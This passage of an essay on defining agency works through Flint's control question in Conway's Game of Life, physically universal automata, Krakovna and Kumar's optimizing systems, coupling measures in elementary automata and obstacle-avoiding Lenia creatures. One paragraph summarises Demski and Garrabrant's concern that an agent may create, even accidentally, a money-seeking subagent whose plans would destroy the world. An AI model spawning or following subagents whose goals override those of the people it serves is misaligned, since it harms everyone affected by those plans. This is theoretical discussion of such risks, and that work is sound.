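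Nearby goals are also a difficulty, since a bacterium moves towards food that may be almost touching it. One can reply that the bacterium is steering its own future state, which is distant in time, but then which systems qualify depends on the length of time we choose. The device in the eight-position world takes at most four ticks to reach its target, so it would be a poor candidate by this standard. A longer track would make it a better candidate without changing how it works.

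### Agents within agents

Cells have boundaries, and so do the organs and bodies they form. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how systems with Markov blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as a nearly endless series of blankets within blankets, whose limits are relative and variable.

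When one agent is part of another, the two may steer towards different outcomes. For example, if the outcome is a company's profit, an employee is a replaceable part, since the company will hire someone else if they leave. But the employee can also find another job, so the company is replaceable if the outcome is the employee's income. We can correctly draw the boundary around either one, so we have to specify the outcome before we can say which one is the agent.

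Demski and Garrabrant discuss conflicts between the levels. An agent that wants to save the world might create a second agent just to make money, and the second agent might propose plans that earn money by destroying the world. They add that an agent could create such subsystems by accident, if it searches through possible solutions and some of them are agents.

A group can also steer towards something that none of its members is aiming at. Suppose two devices push the token at the same time, each by one step per tick, one towards 2 and the other towards 5. A token on 7 gets two pushes to the left and moves to 5. There the second device stops pushing, and the first moves the token to 4, where the two pushes cancel. From any starting position, the token ends on 3 or 4, and it returns to one of them if something knocks it away. If we switch off either device, the token goes to the other's target.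 The pair therefore meets Flint's conditions, with 3 and 4 as its target.

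## Steering and agent detection in cellular automata

The rules of the eight-position world describe the device, so we always knew where to look for whatever did the steering. A cellular automaton, such as Lenia or John Conway's Game of Life, is a harder test because its rules specify only how each cell updates based on its own value and those of its neighbours. In Life, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise it turns off.

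This world is deterministic and we can see all of it. If it contains an agent, the agent has to be a pattern of on and off cells. We can also run the controlled experiment that was impossible in the messy room, by putting every cell back as it was and changing only one. Unlike the laws of physics, though, Life's rule is not reversible, because a grid with a single on cell and a blank grid both become blank after one tick.

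### Controlling a grid from one corner

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, imagines a grid with 10³⁰ rows and 10³⁰ columns. You choose the starting values in the top-left corner, a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. Every other cell starts with a random value, which you can't see when you choose. Flint's "control question" is whether you can fill the corner so that the whole grid resembles a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ ticks. That is enough time to cross the grid, since even a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, could do so in about 4 × 10³⁰ ticks.

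No pattern could succeed against every possible background. Suppose the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, and the rest of the grid is blank. The grid then looks the same after a half-turn, and the rules preserve that symmetry, so it can never form a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint therefore asks for success with at least 99% of the possible backgrounds. He also asks only that the final grid resemble a smiley face, because there are 2 to the power of 10⁶⁰ possible final grids and only 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰ ways to fill the corner.

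As in Flint's earlier test of robustness, we keep the target fixed and vary the conditions. But someone has to choose the corner, the distribution of backgrounds and how close the resemblance must be.

One possible solution is to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and acts to produce the face. People have already built computers out of Life patterns, and these can carry out any computation, although flipping almost any of their on cells would stop them working. Flint conjectures that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". He counts only patterns that could produce any simple shape, which excludes an exploding star even though it affects a large region. If the conjecture is true, we could define AI by its influence, without first identifying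 its inputs and outputs.

Several readers doubted the conjecture. One pointed out that random starting patterns in Life mostly settle into the same kinds of small, stable debris. If some method clears this debris, it should work everywhere, and the designer can build it into the pattern from the start. The pattern would then need to keep track of its position but not to think, and thinking would not help if no such method existed.

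Flint replied that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our universe, yet rearranging it on a large scale seems to require something like an AI. If Life is different, he wants to know why. Another reader said that trees and bacteria started small and reshaped the Earth without intelligence. Flint agreed that they have the property he is interested in and saw no fundamental difference between them and future AIs. This makes the conjecture easier to defend but much less surprising, since it now requires only something that resembles life.

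A third reader thought the test left out what is distinctive about intelligence, because the designer knows the rules and the kind of background in advance. A better test would hide the rules, or fill the rest of the grid with the output of an unknown program, so that the pattern would have to learn.

### Clearing random debris

People who build Life patterns call the debris "ash". It consists of small patterns that stay still or repeat, and a machine that runs into it usually falls apart. In *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion on a forum for these builders, one contributor thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a foolproof way to clear ash. But the contributor said that a machine that copies itself into the cleared space only has to fail less than half the time, because the number of copies then still grows on average.

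Growth on average would not be enough to answer the control question, however. Suppose that in each round a machine either makes one copy or blows up, and that it blows up 40% of the time. The number of machines then grows by an average of 20% per round. But if *s* is the chance that the descendants of one machine eventually die out, then

*s* = 0.4 + 0.6*s*²

because they die out if the machine blows up at once, or if the descendants of both it and its copy die out later. The smaller solution, 2/3, is the correct one. A single machine would therefore fail two times in three. With twelve machines that fail independently, the chance that all their descendants die out is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, and the corner has room for many more than twelve.

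Dave Greene, who co-wrote a book on Life, reported that experiments from October 2021 had made a workable cleaner look much more likely than it had a year earlier. He thought it might let a very slow smiley-face builder succeed more than 99% of the time, though he did not expect it to be foolproof. It is unclear whether Flint's question prompted this work.

Another Life enthusiast has sketched how such a colony might survive. Each machine would build a wall of debris between itself and its copies, so that one explosion did not destroy them all. It would stop copying itself at a certain distance from the first machine. With a rule for which positions to fill in, this could produce the face. Nobody has shown that the design would work. If it did, it would be a counterexample to Flint's conjecture, unless a machine that counts its position and follows fixed instructions is recognisably like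 an AI.

### Automata in which any region can be controlled

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, asked almost the reverse of Flint's question. Instead of controlling a large region from a small one, we choose everything outside a finite region and try to control what happens inside. Let *x* be the region's unknown starting contents, φ the contents we choose for the surroundings, and *f* any function we like. We succeed if there is a number of ticks *T* such that, for every *x*,

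(*x*, φ) becomes (*f*(*x*), ψ) after *T* ticks

Here ψ is whatever ends up in the surroundings. An automaton is physically universal if, for every finite region and every function, some φ achieves this. For example, there must be surroundings that rotate whatever picture the region contains by 90 degrees.

Life is not physically universal, because its rule can destroy information in a region before anything outside the region can reach it. Suppose a 5-by-5 region is blank except for its centre cell, which may be on or off. In both cases, the centre cell and its neighbours are all off one tick later, so no surroundings could make the region's later contents depend on the centre cell's initial state.

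Reversibility is not enough either. In one well-known reversible automaton, one can build walls that nothing can penetrate or move. In his blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson explains that if the region contains a sealed box, no machinery outside can detect whether a particle is bouncing around inside it.

Schaeffer (2014), in a paper also called *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, constructed the first automaton that meets Janzing's condition. Its cells are either empty or contain a particle. At each tick, the rule divides the grid into 2-by-2 blocks and swaps the opposite corners of each block, except that a block with exactly three particles stays as it is. The division then shifts diagonally by one cell. A lone particle therefore travels diagonally until it meets others. The rule is reversible and never creates or destroys particles. Control takes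 place in four stages:

1. All the particles leave the region by known routes, and particles in the surroundings intercept them.
2. A computer in the surroundings works backwards from the escaped particles to find what the region originally contained.
3. It applies *f*, then works backwards again to find which particles would produce the desired result.
4. It sends those particles into the region.

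Salo and Törmä (2015), in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, built a version in which the cells form a single line.

If *f* sets a 5-by-5 region to the same picture whatever it contained, all 2²⁵ possible starting states of the region lead to the same final state. Because the rule is reversible, the surroundings must end in at least 2²⁵ different states, just as the record had to store the token's starting position in the reversible eight-position world.

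The same reasoning shows that Flint's task would be impossible under a reversible rule with random surroundings. For any choice of pattern in the corner, there are 2 to the power of (10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible starting grids, and each would have to lead to a different final grid. If 99% of the cells must match the smiley face, only about 2 to the power of (0.08 × 10⁶⁰) final grids qualify, so nearly every attempt would fail. The corner could absorb at most 10⁴⁰ bits of the disorder. As one reader of Flint's essay observed, AI is possible in our universe only because the universe began with low entropy. If the debris cleaners work, this will be partly because Life's rule can destroy the debris without leaving a record of it, so their success would be little evidence of what small systems can do in a reversible world.

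Janzing proposed physically universal automata as models of a world in which we can shift the boundary between a controller and what it controls. Any finite region can be controlled, including one that was previously part of a controller. Physical universality is a property of the laws, however, and does not identify an agent in any particular grid. For each function, it guarantees only that suitable surroundings exist, and someone still has to set every cell in those surroundings correctly.

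### Defining an optimizing system in Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar formalize Flint's ideas about optimizing systems. They represent the candidate agent as a finite pattern *p* and its surroundings as a pattern *c*, called a context. They write *c*(*p*) for the result of pasting *p*, with a one-cell margin, into *c*. A target is a set *P* of grids. The pattern *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the grid that starts as *c*(*p*) reaches a member of *P* at some later tick. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true.

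Their main example is the eater, a small pattern that can absorb a glider and then recover its own shape. Let *p* be the eater, and let *P* contain only the grid with the eater and nothing else. Suppose *C* contains eight contexts, each with a glider heading for the eater from a different distance. In every case, the eater absorbs the glider and recovers, so all eight starting grids lead to the same final grid. This is a reduction of 3 bits, the same as in the eight-position world. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to a ball in a valley. A hypothetical eater that moved around looking for patterns to absorb would be like the ball with a robot.

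Krakovna and Kumar say that without an operation like pasting, it would be meaningless to ask what the same agent would do in a different context. But the operation requires us to choose in advance which cells belong to the agent, and it identifies the agent only at the start. When a reader asked what happens if a glider leaves the area where we pasted it, Krakovna and Kumar replied that they had not worked out how to find an agent again later.

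The comments led to other corrections. An early version of the post said the eater could absorb any moving pattern that approached it, but a reader pointed out that this is true only of gliders on a particular diagonal. Krakovna and Kumar also removed the empty grid from their examples of optimizing systems. They had included it because it becomes blank again if we add a few isolated live cells, but an isolated cell added far from any finite pattern also vanishes, so by this standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system.

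Another reader preferred to keep it and count the systems separately. Suppose two planets 20 light-years from Earth will collide within 20 years. The universe as a whole robustly reaches a state in which they have collided, but people on Earth play no part in this because nothing they do can affect the planets in time. Checking whether one system can influence another in time works when the two are far apart, but it doesn't separate Filan from his liver, since they affect each other constantly.

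The definition can also miss repairs. Krakovna and Kumar say that a block, a square of four on cells, is not an optimizing system. Yet if we switch off any one of the four, that cell still has exactly three on neighbours, so it comes back on at the next tick. The definition does not test this directly, because a context can change only what surrounds the pattern at the start. A context can include a glider that hits the pattern later, but Krakovna and Kumar accept that some disturbances probably cannot be produced this way. The block cannot repair itself if we switch on a cell next to it. According to one reader, nobody knew whether any pattern could recover no matter which single cell was changed, although the empty grid does so trivially.

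Krakovna and Kumar illustrate their version of retargetability with a glider gun, a pattern that fires a regular stream of gliders. We can rotate the gun to send gliders into any quarter of the grid, and they call it robust for each of these targets. But they allow only contexts containing stationary patterns that are not in the way of the gun or its gliders. Nothing ever disturbs the gun, so it is no more robust in this sense than the device that plays back a fixed list of moves. How impressive a robust pattern is depends on the contexts and the target, and Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of either.

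### Flipping one cell at a time

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, tested what can be learned about agency from influence across a boundary. They used elementary cellular automata, which are lines of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two immediate neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. They arranged 210 cells in a ring, with one rule for a "focal" region of ten cells and another for the remaining 200, and ran each of 2,000 pairs of rules from 16 random starting states.

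After 64 ticks, they flipped one cell and compared the next 32 ticks with an undisturbed run, repeating this for each of the ten focal cells and the five cells just outside each end. If a fair coin toss determines whether the cell is flipped, a later cell carries one bit of information about the toss if its value depends on the flip, and none otherwise. The toss supplies the uncertainty that a deterministic world lacks. The bits can't be summed across cells, because all the affected cells together carry at most one bit about the toss.

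They averaged the results into three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *X* is how widely a flip inside the focal region affects the cells outside that it could reach.
- *Y* is how widely a flip outside affects the focal cells that it could reach.
- *S* is how much of the effect of an inside flip remains inside during the last 16 ticks. To measure it, the experimenters kept resetting the outside cells to their undisturbed values, so that the effect could not leave and come back.

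They then defined coupling as *S*(*X* + *Y*) and directional influence as *S*(*X* − *Y*). Coupling was positive for 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs. In 725 of these, the region affected its surroundings more than they affected it, and in the other 900 the influence was mainly inward. Both scores were zero for the remaining 375 pairs. Neither direction of influence is therefore unusual.

Five comparisons in which all 210 cells followed the same rule show what coupling measures.

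| Rule | What each cell does | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turns off | 0 |
| 204 | Keeps its value | 0 |
| 170 | Copies its right-hand neighbour | 0 |
| 90 | Turns on if exactly one neighbour is on, otherwise off | 0.12 |
| 30 | Follows a rule that produces irregular patterns | 0.28 |

Rule 204 keeps a disturbance inside the region where it starts, and rule 170 passes it on without keeping it. Rules 90 and 30 both keep a disturbance and pass it on, but no one specified anything for either rule to regulate.

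A system can even get a low coupling score because it steers well. If the device in the eight-position world returns a token to 3 within four ticks, no trace of the disturbance remains in the device or the token, so *S* would be zero. LuValle and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an error can lead to a low score, and that a low score for this reason is not evidence against agency.

Their claim about necessity comes from a separate theorem. Suppose a regulator faces a random yes-or-no challenge. A sensor detects it, the sensor's reading determines an action, and the action determines a response, which has to match the challenge. If the response is wrong with probability ε, where ε is less than one half, then each of the three links must carry at least

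1 − h(ε) bits

Here h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. A regulator that is right 78.8% of the time, for example, needs at least 0.25 bits at every link. The theorem applies only if the challenge is unpredictable, no single response works for both challenges, and the challenge cannot affect the response by another route. It does not cover a tilted track that brings every token to 3, because one fixed arrangement works for every starting position.

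To show that information is not sufficient, LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers with the same error rates of 10%, 5% and 10% at the three links, so the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits in both. One controller matches the challenge 78.8% of the time, while the other reverses every action and matches it 21.2% of the time. Reversing the actions is the same fault as swapping the wires in the token device's motor. We can tell the controllers apart only if we know which response counts as correct, and the experimenters supplied that.

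LuValle and colleagues also chose the boundary. With one pair of rules, influence was mainly inward when the focal region was six cells wide and mainly outward when it was twenty. Widening the region also changed which rule some of the cells followed, so this result does not show what happens if we redraw the boundary in an unchanged world. They propose comparing different boundaries under fixed rules, but have not yet done so.

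### How Lenia creatures turn away

The creatures that Cool and colleagues studied in Lenia come closer to steering in the ordinary sense. Each cell in Lenia responds to a weighted average of the cells around it, and cells near a blocked area averaged only the neighbours still available to them. A creature could begin to turn before its body reached the blocked area because the cells at its edge were already missing some of their usual input.

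Small blocked patches on a creature's right side generally made it turn left, and vice versa. The creature that avoided blocked areas best had a thin strip at the centre of its front where a patch was fatal, surrounded by areas where a patch made it turn. When it approached a blockage at an angle, it usually started turning before the blockage reached the fatal strip. The creature that usually died had little chance to turn, because patches were fatal along most of its front. Another creature had no fatal areas at this scale, although some patches changed it into something else. It turned only weakly and tended to follow the edges of blocked regions.

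Cool and colleagues argue that a creature is capable of avoidance only if it can change direction while remaining the same creature, and if disturbances actually change its direction. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that it will turn the right way. The researchers note that the creatures turn away from blocked areas rather than towards them because of how they happen to be built.

The results also depend on what counts as the same creature. To measure recovery, the researchers sorted the values of all the active cells by size and compared the list with a typical one for that creature. They counted a creature as recovered if the average difference over five consecutive ticks was within its normal range. The list doesn't include the cells' positions, so a creature whose cells had been scrambled would have the same list, though it would probably fall apart too quickly to be counted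 as recovered. They say the measure reliably distinguished the outcomes they cared about.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, the avoidance looks like a side effect of the way the creatures keep their shape, rather than something they do because it helps them survive. The test would require a version of Lenia in which turning away was fatal and going straight was safe. A creature whose cells responded to missing information as before would presumably still turn away, since it has no way to learn from the result. Including the process that created the creature in the test probably would not change this conclusion, because nobody designed or selected these creatures for avoidance.
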